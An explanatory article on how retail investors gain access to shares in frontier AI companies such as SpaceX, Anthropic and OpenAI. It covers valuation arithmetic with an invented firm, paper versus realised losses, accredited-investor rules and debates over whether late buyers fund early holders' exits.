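# Retail investors and shares in frontier AI companies: who captures the gains and who bears the losses

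## How shares in an AI company pass from founders to ordinary savers

Frontier AI companies build the most capable AI models. Some, such as Google and Meta, have traded on stock exchanges for many years. Three others grew very large as private companies: OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the developer of Claude; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, which took over his AI company xAI in February 2026. While they were private, retail investors (people investing their own savings, rather than funds, banks or other institutions) had few ways to own part of them. SpaceX shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 12 June 2026 and Anthropic shares on 19 November 2026. OpenAI is still private.

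SpaceX and Anthropic were each worth well over a trillion dollars when the public could first buy shares, and most of that value had built up while they were private. Some people argue that the companies let the public in too late. Others worry more that new buyers' money may be used to cash out early shareholders. Defenders of the system reply that early investors took risks and that later prices are fair. A fourth group doubts that buying shares can spread the gains from AI widely at all. To judge between these views, it helps to know how a share gets from a founder to a saver's retirement fund and what its price means at each stage.

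### From the founding to the stock exchange

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone with 1% of the shares owns 1% of what remains after the company has paid its debts, subject to any special rights that other shares carry. The founders of Larch, an invented AI company, create 8 million shares and buy them for one cent each, or $80,000 in all. Their shares are common stock, whose owners are paid last if the company closes or is sold.

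Larch cannot match the salaries of large technology companies, so it sets aside another 1 million shares for its staff. Some employees receive options, which let them buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. Others receive restricted stock units (RSUs), each of which entitles the employee to one share after they meet conditions such as length of service.

Training AI models costs far more than founders can pay, so Larch raises the money by selling new shares to private investors in funding rounds. These investors usually get preferred stock, which carries extra rights, most often the right to recover a set sum before common stockholders receive anything. US rules limit most of these sales to institutions and accredited investors, people who qualify mainly by income or wealth. Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion. Forge Global, a marketplace for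 private shares, lists the round's largest block as 70.1 million preferred shares at $589.01 each, convertible one-for-one into common stock.

A company can stay private for a decade or more, and an employee may want to sell shares before it goes public, perhaps to buy a house. Larch can arrange a tender offer, in which staff and other shareholders may sell shares at a set price to outside investors or to the company itself. When outsiders buy, the number of shares stays the same and all the cash goes to the sellers.

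An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, describing its business, finances and risks. Investment banks then collect orders within an indicated price range, set a single price the evening before trading starts, and decide how many shares each buyer gets, known as the buyer's allocation. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its statement on 1 June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. It first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold 980 million at $83 (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and the banks then used an option to buy 147 million more.

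Most of that money went to the company. According to Anthropic (2026), existing holders sold 23.6 million of the 1.127 billion shares in the offering, or about 2%. Those shares were worth roughly $2 billion, compared with $91.6 billion for Anthropic. Founders and early investors therefore do not necessarily sell their shares at the IPO. Most sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set time after the IPO, and those who want to sell do so later on the exchange.

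Once trading begins, anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares at whatever price another holder will accept. The company receives nothing from these trades. At first, only a small part of its shares, called the float, can be traded, because the rest are subject to the lock-up.

Index funds are usually the last to buy. An index, such as the S&P 500, is a list of shares with a weight for each, and an index fund buys what is on the list instead of picking companies. It therefore normally buys Larch only after the firm that runs the index adds it, though some index rules now admit a very large new listing within weeks. Many indices also count only the float when setting a company's weight, so their funds buy more as lock-ups end. A founder can then sell one of the original one-cent shares to an index fund on the exchange, and a person whose workplace retirement account holds that fund will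 own a small part of Larch, quite possibly without having decided to.

### How a valuation comes about

Newspapers report that a private company "is worth" some number of billions. The number is normally a post-money valuation, which is a multiplication:

post-money valuation = price per share in the round × all shares after the round

The pre-money valuation, which is the company's implied value before the investment, equals the post-money valuation minus the new cash. The new investors' share of the company equals the new cash divided by the post-money valuation.

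In its first round, Larch sells 1 million preferred shares at $10 each. The founders hold 8 million shares and another 1 million are for staff, so Larch has 10 million shares in total and a post-money valuation of $100 million. The investors have put in $10 million and own a tenth of the company. Two years later, Larch's models are selling well, and other investors buy 500,000 new shares at $200 each.

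| Event | Price per share | Shares sold | All shares afterwards | Valuation | Cash to Larch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | $0.01 | 8 million new | 8 million | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| First round | $10 | 1 million new | 10 million, with staff shares | $100 million | $10 million |
| Second round | $200 | 500,000 new | 10.5 million | $2.1 billion | $100 million |
| Tender offer | $250 | 100,000 existing | 10.5 million | $2.625 billion | none |
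| IPO | $300 | 1.5 million new | 12 million | $3.6 billion | $450 million |

Between the first round and the second, the valuation rises by $2 billion. New investment accounts for $100 million of that. The other $1.9 billion comes from applying the new price to the 10 million older shares, which rise from $10 to $200 each. In the tender offer, outsiders spend $25 million on less than 1% of the shares, and the company's valuation rises by $525 million. By the IPO, Larch has received about $560 million from investors in total and is valued at $3.6 billion.

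Valuing a company by multiplying its latest share price by its number of shares is not fraudulent, and that price is often the best evidence of what one share would fetch. But the keenest buyers paid that price for a small slice of the company, and nobody has tested what all the shares would fetch together. In a private round, the calculation also treats every share as equal to the newest preferred share. Common stock lacks that share's extra rights, so the total tends to overstate the company's value. Once a company has listed, the same calculation, using the price of the last trade on the exchange, gives its market capitalisation.

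Anthropic's May funding round priced its shares at $589.01 and valued the company at $965 billion after the investment, which implies about 1.64 billion shares. The block that Forge Global listed was some 4% of that total, and the entire $65 billion round was under 7%. Existing owners wrote up their holdings to match such prices. Amazon, an early investor in Anthropic, reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter that came mainly from its preferred stock in the company, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter from capefearadvisors. This gain came from revaluing the stake and did not require a sale.

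Headlines about valuations can also overstate how much earlier owners have gained, because the figures may include newly raised cash and the value of newly issued shares. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation "including money raised", almost double the $157 billion of the previous October. Without the $40 billion, investors were valuing the existing company at $260 billion. If the $157 billion also included the cash from its own round, the earlier owners' stake had gained about two thirds in value. Their gain per share was smaller still if OpenAI had issued shares to staff in the meantime.

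OpenAI's post-money valuation counts promised money as if it were cash. OpenAI (2026) announced on 31 March 2026 that it had closed a round with $122 billion "in committed capital" at $852 billion post-money, which values the company at $730 billion before the round. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reported that Amazon promised $50 billion of the total, with $35 billion of it conditional on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone.

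### Paper losses and losses of money paid in

Suppose Larch's shares list at $300 and then fall to $150. Its market capitalisation drops from $3.6 billion to $1.8 billion, and the press reports that investors have lost $1.8 billion. How much each investor has gained or lost depends on the price they paid.

A founder who paid one cent a share has lost $150 a share in value since last month but is still $149.99 ahead. This is a paper loss, meaning that the quoted value of a holding has fallen but the holder has not lost any of the money they put in. An investor from the first round still has fifteen times the original stake. Later buyers would lose part of the money they put in if they sold now. Those who bought in the second round, at $200 a share, would get back three quarters of it, those who bought in the tender offer 60%, and those who bought in the IPO half.

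If nobody has traded since the IPO, the second-round investors' shares are now worth $25 million less than they paid, the tender-offer buyers' $10 million less and the IPO buyers' $225 million less. These losses total $260 million, or about 14% of the $1.8 billion in the headline. The remaining $1.54 billion is paper gains that holders had at $300 and have since lost. Nearly all of those gains belonged to founders, staff and first-round investors, and the other $55 million belonged to the second-round and tender-offer buyers, who were briefly in profit.

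Buyers lose more if the lock-up ends before the fall and the founders sell 3 million of their shares on the exchange at $300, to index funds and individual savers. The founders collect $900 million. When the price halves, the new owners of those shares are $450 million below cost, which raises the total for all buyers from $260 million to $710 million. The headline figure is still $1.8 billion. Every sale by an early holder to a late buyer (someone who first buys at or after the listing, or shortly before it through an intermediary) replaces a share that cost almost nothing with one that cost the full price. The harm a crash does to savers therefore depends heavily on how many shares have changed hands beforehand, and at what prices.

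The two kinds of loss can overlap. A late buyer who keeps the shares when the price falls to $150 has only a paper loss so far, and the price may recover, but this person's own savings are at stake, and anyone who needs the money that year has to sell. An employee who borrowed against shares at $300, or who owed tax on them at that price, can end up out of pocket despite having paid nothing for the shares themselves. An economist would add that a founder who was free to sell at $300 and did not has become poorer, whatever the shares once cost. The distinction covers only who would have less money than they started with, so it leaves out some changes in wealth.

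### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

The real companies' valuations need some adjustment before anyone can compare them because, unlike Larch's, they are not all measured on the same basis.

In May 2026 SpaceX told its shareholders that its last private price was $526.59 a share, or $105.32 after a five-for-one split, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026). A split changes the number of shares and the price of each without changing what anyone owns. Fortune (2026) calculated that the IPO price of $135 valued the company at about $1.77 trillion, which implies about 12.6 billion shares before the IPO added new ones. At the private price of $105.32, those shares were worth roughly $1.3 trillion.

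The amount SpaceX reported raising also needs correcting. SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) gives gross proceeds of $85.7 billion, but its prospectus, the *S-1/A*, gives that figure as the amount left after the banks' fees and other costs. The 638.9 million shares sold at $135 each come to $86.25 billion before those costs.

Anthropic also split its shares, so its share prices of $589.01 in May and $83 in November are not directly comparable. Its total valuation rose from $965 billion to about $1.5 trillion between those dates. Alongside the IPO, it sold $26 billion of non-voting shares, also at $83 each, to seven business partners including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

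In a funding round that is still open, OpenAI first sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When investors showed less interest than it had expected, it cut the plan to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). No one lost money from the cut, since no one had bought at the higher valuation. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), relaying a CNBC report, put the money raised by 12 November at $15 billion. The $1.25 trillion excludes the new cash, as 杨 (2026) noted from earlier CNBC reporting in *OpenAI即将完成300亿美元融资，估值1.25万亿美元*, so it is comparable to March's pre-money valuation of $730 billion, not the post-money $852 billion.

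| Company | Last private valuation | Listing | IPO price | Raised in the IPO, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (includes xAI) | Roughly $1.3 trillion, from a value of $105.32 a share (May 2026) | 12 June 2026 | $135 | $86.25 billion |
| Anthropic | $965 billion post-money (May 2026) | 19 November 2026 | $83 | $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company |
| OpenAI | $852 billion post-money (March 2026); open round at $1.25 trillion pre-money | Private; expects to list in the first half of 2027 | None yet | None yet |

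## The view that the public was let in too late

Several executives, regulators and members of Congress think the public generally gets to buy into fast-growing companies too late. They argue that companies now stay private through their fastest growth, and that US law restricts who may invest in private companies mainly by wealth, so the gains from that growth go to people who are already rich.

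Vlad Tenev, chief executive of the brokerage app Robinhood, called it "a big tragedy" that most of the interesting gains now happen in private markets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Robinhood CEO Regrets Retail Can't Tap Private Markets* (2025). In 2026 he complained that anyone can buy a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that often begins as a joke, while the rules treat OpenAI and SpaceX as too risky for most savers, Asianet Newsable reported. Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, wrote in *Larry Fink's 2025 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors* that only the wealthiest or largest investors can buy into the fastest-growing private companies. In *Larry Fink's 2026 Annual Chairman's Letter to Investors*, he warned that AI could widen inequality if ownership does not broaden too. Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), said that "the presence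 of risk is not grounds for the perpetuation of exclusion" and treated access as a matter of freedom and fairness in *Opening Remarks At Private Markets Roundtable* (2026).

Tenev and Fink both have a commercial interest in this argument. Robinhood runs a listed fund of private shares, which invested $75 million in OpenAI in April 2026, according to Axios' *You can buy OpenAI shares on Robinhood now* (2026). BlackRock has bought firms that manage private infrastructure and private loans, and Fink acknowledged that some readers would think he was "talking my own book". He also writes far more in his letters about power grids, ports and lending than about young technology companies. None of this makes the argument wrong, and Atkins, who has no product to sell, makes much the same case.

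### Why companies stay private for longer

*Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets Through Regulatory Simplification* reports that more than 7,800 companies were listed on US exchanges in the mid-1990s, and that the number had fallen by roughly 40% by the time Atkins became chairman in 2025. It also cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that the median age of companies at their IPO rose from eight years in the mid-1990s to twelve in 2025. Atkins said companies now tend to list after their fourth or fifth large funding round, whereas they once listed at a stage closer to today's second or third.

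For the AI companies, though, age at listing is a poor measure of how much growth the public missed. SpaceX listed 24 years after its founding, but Anthropic listed after only five, which would have been young even in the 1990s. Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Anthropic IPO opens retail access to AI at scale* (Randall, 2026). The public missed most of the rise in its value because private investors could supply tens of billions of dollars during that growth.

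One common explanation for late listings is that being a public company has become too expensive. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) blames lawsuits and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the rules on company accounts after a series of frauds. It concedes that these costs burden smaller companies most. They can hardly have been Anthropic's main reason to put off listing, since it raised $65 billion in a single private round.

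The economists Michael Ewens and Joan Farre-Mensa offer an explanation that fits the AI companies better. They argue that Congress made it much easier to raise money privately, above all through the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996. The act overrode state rules on many private share sales, so a company no longer had to satisfy each state separately. It also let funds that invest in start-ups take on more investors. Before 1996, such a fund could have no more than 100 unless it registered and accepted regulation like a mutual fund's. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Regulatory Changes, Private Equity Markets, and the Decline of IPOs*, a fund can now take money from any number of "qualified purchasers" without registering. These are individuals with at least $5 million in investments and institutions with at least $25 million.

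With more private money available, start-ups could grow to a size that few private companies had reached before. Fewer of them went public, and those that did were older. In *The Deregulation of the Private Equity Markets and the Decline in IPOs*, Ewens and Farre-Mensa see this as founders using their increased bargaining power over investors to stay private, rather than as a breakdown of the IPO market. It is less certain how much of the decline the 1996 act explains. A 2018 draft of the paper called deregulation "a key driver", while the published abstract calls the act "one of a number of factors". LexBlog sets out another hypothesis, that fiercer competition led weaker start-ups to sell themselves to larger companies instead of listing. That might explain many missing IPOs, but not why the strongest companies waited.

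A second law, the JOBS Act of 2012, removed some of the pressure to go public. A US company with more than $10 million in assets must register its shares and publish regular accounts once too many people hold them, even if it has never sold shares to the public. The limit used to be 500 holders, which Google and Facebook both reached before they listed. A company that has to publish its accounts anyway has less to gain from staying private. The Act raised the limit to 2,000 holders, or 500 who are not accredited investors, and excluded employees who received their shares as pay. A fund normally counts as one holder, however many people have money in it. A company with thousands of employee shareholders can therefore stay private indefinitely, but it still has a reason to keep ordinary savers off its list of shareholders.

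The JOBS Act also made it easier for smaller companies to be public by lightening their reporting rules. One academic study found that listings rose by 25% as a result, according to Semafor (2025). The cost of being public therefore seems to matter to small companies, even if it explains little about the AI giants.

This history strengthens the complaint about fairness in one respect. As companies changed their habits, Congress also made it easier for wealthy people and institutions to finance private companies on a very large scale, while most savers had no comparable way in.

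### The accredited investor test

The second step of the argument concerns how the SEC defines an accredited investor, the kind of buyer to whom companies may sell shares without the disclosures that a public offering requires. An individual can qualify in any of these ways:

- a net worth above $1 million, alone or with a spouse or partner, not counting the main home;
- an income above $200,000 in each of the last two years, or $300,000 with a spouse or partner, and the expectation of as much this year;
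- certain professional credentials, such as the Series 7 licence that stockbrokers hold, or a senior position at the company selling the shares.

The SEC set the $1 million and $200,000 thresholds in 1982 and added the joint income threshold in 1988, according to the law firm Goodwin (2020). It has never raised them for inflation, although $200,000 in 1982 is worth more than $600,000 today. As a result, the share of households that qualify has grown from 1.8% to almost 20%, according to American Action Forum's *The Accredited Investor Definition*. *Democratizing Private Markets*, by Robinhood's chief economic adviser, Naomi Boyd (2026), puts the share at only 12.6% in 2024, but on either figure at least four in five households do not qualify.

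Atkins criticized the test in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Capital Formation and the INVEST Act* (2026), noting that a finance professor who earns $100,000 a year may not qualify, while someone who has inherited a fortune does. Boyd supports this criticism with research on household finance showing that financial knowledge varies widely among people with the same income, and that well-paid employees often fail to collect money their employers would add to their pensions. She also cites a finding that financial knowledge is a better predictor of share ownership than wealth is. But that finding doesn't show that knowledgeable people choose shares well, and picking private companies is harder than buying an index fund.

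The professor's case addresses only half of the reason for the rule. The SEC wanted investors who could both understand a private offering and survive losing the money. A professor with modest savings may understand the risk perfectly and still be unable to afford the loss. A rule that tested only knowledge would let in the professor and keep out an heir who understands nothing but can afford the loss, even though the professor needs more protection from ruin.

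Most reforms now under discussion would add a test of knowledge and leave the wealth thresholds in place. In December 2025 the House of Representatives passed the INVEST Act, a bill to make raising capital easier, with bipartisan support. Its backers included the Republicans French Hill and Ann Wagner. The bill would have the SEC set up a free exam, and anyone who passed would become an accredited investor. It would also raise the wealth and income thresholds with inflation, which would slow growth in the share of households that qualify by money alone. The bill was still pending in the Senate when Atkins praised it in February 2026.

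On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on an exam of its own, which FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, would write. It also asked whether to accept qualified accountants, financial planners and Chartered Financial Analysts. These requests did not change the existing test.

How many people gain access through the exam would depend on how hard it is. The INVEST Act calls for one that a financially sophisticated person "would be unlikely to fail", according to a legal bulletin on Mondaq. Boyd wants savers of all backgrounds to be able to pass after reasonable preparation, and she would let brokers offer the exam in their apps. NASAA, which represents state securities regulators, would rather combine an exam with practical experience and opposes using the industry's existing entry-level test. Tenev would go furthest and let investors certify for themselves that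 they understand the risks.

### Whether savers would get the good deals

The third step, that the wealth test enriched people who were already rich, is the weakest. Passing the test makes it legal for a company to sell someone shares, but the company does not have to offer any, and founders chose which eligible investors to let in. A dentist who earns $250,000 a year is an accredited investor but still could not have bought into Anthropic's early rounds just by asking.

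Suppose Larch, the invented AI company, wants to raise $100 million and investors offer $500 million. Larch will pick those who can write large cheques, introduce customers or put in more money later. A rival with weaker models also wants $100 million, but professional investors offer it only $40 million, so it has good reason to invite savers to supply the other $60 million. If the law let savers into both rounds, they would mostly be offered shares in the rival. Less informed buyers would end up with what better informed buyers had turned down, which economists call adverse selection.

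Boyd accepts that the danger is real, although her employer sells access to private companies. She writes that the best private equity funds attract more institutional money than they can use, and that the gap between good and bad funds is far wider than in public markets. The research she cites also found that managers who did well with one fund tended to do well with the next, so a saver who cannot get into the best funds gives up much of the benefit. Ben Haber, who runs the private-markets firm Monark, said in Sacra's *Ben Haber, CEO of Monark, on building the DTCC* that small investment platforms often cannot get the best assets either.

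Robinhood's purchase of OpenAI shares is some evidence against the objection, since a fund open to anyone was able to invest in one of the most sought-after private companies in the world. But the purchase was equal to less than 0.1% of the round OpenAI had closed less than three weeks earlier, and it came after investors had valued the company at $852 billion. Savers can gain access to a strong company and still miss the earlier rounds, when shares were cheaper.

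Advocates of wider access reply with several safeguards, and they stress pooled funds most. A registered fund has a board, limits on borrowing and regular reports on what its holdings are worth. Savers can sell their shares in it on an exchange or, with some funds, back to the fund at set times. Until 2025, SEC staff stopped such funds from putting more than 15% of their assets into private funds unless they sold only to accredited investors with at least $25,000 to invest. The law firm Dechert reports that the staff has dropped that policy, with the support of the SEC's investor advisory committee. A large fund comes closer than the other safeguards to answering the objection, because it can invest enough to interest a company and can employ people to judge the offer. It still has to compete with institutions for the best deals, and savers pay for its services.

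The SEC's September proposals would let more of these funds pay their managers a share of the profits, as private funds do. The hope is that managers who now work mainly for the wealthy would be more willing to serve everyone else. That might improve the choice of companies, but managers would also take a larger share of any gain.

As another safeguard, Boyd proposes that very large private companies disclose a limited set of standard facts, without the quarterly detail that public companies provide. Savers could then recognize a poor offer more easily, or bargain for a lower price, but they would be no more likely to receive a good offer.

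A cap on the amount invested addresses the part of the rule that an exam leaves out, which is whether investors can afford to lose their money. Senator Tim Scott, who now chairs the Senate Banking Committee, proposed a cap in the previous Congress in his Empowering Main Street in America Act. It would have let people who are not accredited put up to 10% of their investments, annual income or net worth excluding their main home, whichever was highest, into private offerings. Someone with an income of $60,000, investments of $40,000 and a net worth of $50,000 outside the home could have invested $6,000. Losing all of it would hurt but not ruin them, though a cap would not make bad deals any less common. Some supporters of access think such limits are essential. An opinion piece in Fortune (2025) calls the wealth test arbitrary but also warns that savers lost heavily in the dot-com bubble when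 platforms put trading volume first.

Atkins also proposes bringing companies to the stock exchange earlier, which would avoid much of the problem because founders do not choose the buyers on an exchange. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies report twice a year instead of every quarter and excusing about 81% of them from having an auditor check their internal financial controls. Savers could invest sooner but would have less information, and it is doubtful that lower compliance costs would persuade a company like Anthropic to list earlier.

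The two remedies may also work against each other. If Ewens and Farre-Mensa are right, companies list late because private money is plentiful and lets founders keep control. Opening private funds to millions of savers would add to that money. Savers who held the right fund would gain, but companies would have even less reason to list early, and everyone who waited for the IPO could end up buying even later.

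## The view that late buyers pay for the exit of early holders

Some critics worry more about the losses savers may now take on than about the gains they missed. Founders, employees and early investors hold shares that cost them little, and they need buyers to turn those shares into money. On this view, AI companies open their shares to the public once early holders want to sell and better informed investors have become reluctant to pay more, which makes savers the buyers of last resort.

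Skrobonja (2026) argues in *The IPO Is the Exit, Not the Entry* that people who buy into a hyped IPO are usually just helping early investors cash out. Skrobonja is a financial adviser who favours investing in private companies instead, so his remedy is the same earlier access that Robinhood and BlackRock want. Three other advisers similarly told Greenberg (2026), in *IPO scarcity rush is a trap*, that the "smart money" had bought into companies like SpaceX and Anthropic long before any listing, and that savers who chase a first-day jump in the price take the greatest risk.

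### Why late buyers might pay too much

Sellers usually know more than buyers. An executive at Larch, the invented AI company, sees this week's sales and knows whether the next model is working, while a saver has only the prospectus and the news. US law makes a company liable for misleading statements in its registration statement, and it forbids insiders to trade on important facts the public does not have. But a company may choose to list in a good year, and its early holders may wait to sell until the price looks high to them. If their timing is good more often than not, the people who buy from them will do badly on average.

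Early holders also sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. A founder with nearly all their wealth in one company would be prudent to sell some shares even at a price they thought low. Anthropic also did not list at an obviously flattering moment. Eight days before it set the IPO price, it disclosed in a filing that its adjusted operating margin, the share of revenue left after most running costs, had fallen from 19% to 15% in one quarter. According to *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026), the company also disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue that year had come from customers it later found to have broken its rules. It warned that stricter enforcement would slow its growth.

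Critics also argue that savers care less about price. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the private-markets data firm PitchBook, said that individuals' money is "less sensitive to price". Banks that rely on it can therefore charge more for shares than institutions alone would support. *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026) included his remark and cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic might set aside 15% to 20% of its IPO for retail investors. SpaceX first planned to set aside 30% but settled on about 20%.

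Savers can raise the price even if they place only a fifth of the orders. Suppose Larch wants to sell 1.5 million shares. Institutions would buy all of them at $300, but only 1.2 million at $330. If savers order 300,000 shares whatever the price, the banks can sell the whole issue at $330, and every buyer, including the institutions, pays $30 more per share.

Research by Jay Ritter, the finance professor who compiled the figures on companies' age at listing, suggests, however, that banks often set IPO prices too low. He told Roberts (2026), in *From SpaceX to Jersey Mike's, companies are finally taking retail investors seriously*, that banks do this systematically so that favoured clients can resell at a profit, and that they would rather not share those bargains with savers. He knew of no link between retail buying and an IPO's success. A low IPO price costs the company and its early holders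 money. Savers who receive no allocation can still overpay when trading starts, but they may be buying from a bank's client who got the shares the night before. In that case, the client makes the profit, rather than a founder.

There is little sign from the weeks before Anthropic's IPO that savers pushed the price above what institutions would pay. On 6 November, Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a fall in technology shares had made key investors wary of a $1.5 trillion valuation. Five days later, Bloomberg reported orders for several times the shares on offer, driven by very large orders of the kind institutions place. The final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Savers' orders may have added a few dollars to the share price, but outsiders cannot tell because banks keep their order books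 private.

A share price can fall soon after an IPO even when demand from individuals is strong. *Retail Investors Oversubscribed This AI IPO 400 Times. It Fell 32% Anyway* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a South Korean AI infrastructure company whose shares fell by almost a third on their first day, despite enormous IPO orders from individuals. A single listing in another country is weak evidence of how often this happens.

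Companies have another reason to want savers as shareholders. Scott Coyle, whose firm Click Capital Markets supplies IPO shares to retail brokerages, told Roberts that individuals are "stickier" than institutions and tend to keep their shares when a company does badly. Critics could see a danger in this, because savers who refuse to sell in a downturn help hold the price up while better informed holders sell.

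Index funds have even less choice, since they must normally buy whatever their index adds, at the market price.

### Warnings from Senator Warren and an investor group

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, has pressed this case most prominently in Congress. Two days before SpaceX listed, she asked the SEC to delay the IPO, which went ahead on schedule. She wrote that the IPO posed significant risks to ordinary investors' retirement savings while carrying "enormous advantages for SpaceX insiders", according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Calls on SEC to Delay SpaceX IPO* (2026). She objected that index funds would force millions of savers to own the shares. She also wanted SpaceX to drop a rule that sends shareholders' disputes to private arbitrators, because she saw the courts as one of the few checks left on Musk's control.

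Warren wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 27 October 2026, the day after the company made its registration statement public. She sent four pages of questions and asked for answers by 3 November. Several concerned what a buyer would be paying for:

- how Anthropic would justify a valuation that could approach $2 trillion;
- what spending it had committed to and could not cancel;
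- how its ties to large technology companies, including Amazon and Broadcom, affected its finances;
- how much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing link to it.

The last two matter because some of Anthropic's investors also do business with it. If part of its growth depended on money those investors had put in, a saver who assumed that growth came from ordinary sales would pay too much for the shares.

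Warren also asked how Anthropic could ensure that its technology would not threaten humanity's existence, whether its safety controls were keeping pace with its models, and how raising money on the stock market would affect the risks. According to Dina, Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the letter. It is unclear whether the company answered Warren by the deadline. *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注* (杨, 2026) found no public sign that the letter had delayed the IPO. Targeted News Service carried a notice of another statement from Warren on 18 November, the day before trading began.

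Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) described Warren as warning in October that Americans could be left "Holding the Bag". She had used the same phrase about AI as a whole at a June hearing, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026). By the day of the listing, Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026) was reporting that she and others feared for the global financial system. That worry is separate from the one about early holders, because a collapse in Anthropic's value could hurt lenders and suppliers even if its founders never sold a share, and founders could sell at the peak price without causing a wider crisis.

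On 10 November, the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, urged prospective buyers of Anthropic shares to be cautious. It had already asked Morgan Stanley, one of the banks running the IPO, to postpone it. An earlier call for delay was based on safety concerns, according to the Investing.com report *SOC Investment Group urges Anthropic to delay $2 trillion IPO*. The group's campaign therefore does little to support the claim that savers were overpaying early holders.

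### Where the money went

The claim that savers' money cashed out early holders fits Anthropic's IPO badly, because holders sold very few of the shares. The split in Anthropic's pricing announcement, valued at the IPO price of $83, works out as follows:

| Shares sold in the IPO | Number | Value | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares in the base offering | 956.4 million | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
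| New shares under the banks' option | 147 million | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing shares | 23.6 million | $2.0 billion | Early holders |

Dina reported that Anthropic's seven founders planned to sell $1.75 billion of stock. That matches the value of 23.6 million shares at $74, the middle of the first price range, so the founders were probably the only holders who sold in the offering. In SpaceX's IPO, fees and other costs explain the entire difference between what buyers paid and what the company kept, which implies that early holders sold no shares.

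A few early investors in Anthropic tried to sell before the listing. The brokerage JonesTrading was marketing a block worth up to $500 million at 3% to 5% above the IPO price, though the block was tiny compared with the offering. Anthropic said it did not recognise transfers it had not approved, so buyers risked having the company reject the transfer as well as a fall in the price.

Early holders can gain from an inflated IPO price without selling anything, because the extra cash goes into a company they mostly own. Say Larch's 10.5 million existing shares are really worth $300 each, or $3.15 billion, and new buyers pay $330 each for 1.5 million more. Larch receives $495 million, which brings its value to $3.645 billion, or $303.75 a share. New buyers have lost $26.25 a share, and early holders have gained $3.75 a share. In total, about $39 million has moved from the new buyers to the early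 holders.

The gain on each old share is small because it is spread across so many shares. Suppose Anthropic's shares were worth a fifth less than $83 after the IPO. The buyers would have overpaid by about $19 billion, but that would have added only about a dollar to each of the roughly 17 billion older shares, leaving aside the separate sale to business partners. An early holder who sold a share at $83 would get $16.60 more than it was worth. So if late buyers do enrich early holders on a large scale, it will be mostly through sales on the exchange after the IPO.

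### Sales after the listing

Once the lock-up ends, early holders can sell on the public market instead of waiting for a tender offer or finding a private buyer. Critics can therefore accept that Anthropic received nearly all the IPO money and still argue that the listing let early holders cash out.

Early holders kept about fifteen shares for each one sold in Anthropic's IPO. If they later sold a tenth of those at $83, they would receive about $140 billion, one and a half times what the IPO raised. Savers would not buy all of those shares themselves, because pension funds and other institutions also trade on the exchange, but some savers would own shares indirectly through those institutions.

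This view is correct only if early holders sold heavily and the people who bought from them then earned poor returns. Early holders who sell just before a long rise give the buyers a bargain. If they keep their shares and the price falls, most of the loss is a paper loss of their own.

Researchers can check part of this from public records. Directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 10% of a listed US company's shares must normally report their trades within two business days. Other employees and smaller investors do not have to, and a venture fund may hand its shares to its own backers, who can then sell without announcing it. Researchers would also need to compare the shares' returns with those of similar technology companies over several years, because a fall across all technology shares would not show that insiders at Anthropic or SpaceX had known anything other investors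 did not.

If early holders of one company sell heavily and its shares then slump, the timing could be chance. Repeated sales shortly before bad news would be harder to explain as chance, particularly if the same holders had kept their shares before good news.

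## The view that early holders were paid for risk and later prices are fair

Defenders of the system accept that early holders made enormous gains and that most savers could buy only later, but they deny that this wronged anyone. They argue that early investors backed many companies that were likely to fail, and that the public notices only the few that succeeded. In their view, once a company lists, its share price reflects what people know about it, so late buyers pay a fair price. Savers who do not want to judge companies can buy a fund that holds the whole market, and the cheapest of these charge only a few hundredths of a percent a year.

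### The failures behind a winner

Venture capital funds invest in young companies on behalf of pension funds, universities and wealthy people. Suppose one fund puts $1 million into each of 20 start-ups, including Larch.

| Result | Companies | Money invested | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 14 | $14 million | Nothing |
| Returned the stake | 5 | $5 million | $5 million |
| Larch | 1 | $1 million | $60 million |
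| Whole fund | 20 | $20 million | $65 million |

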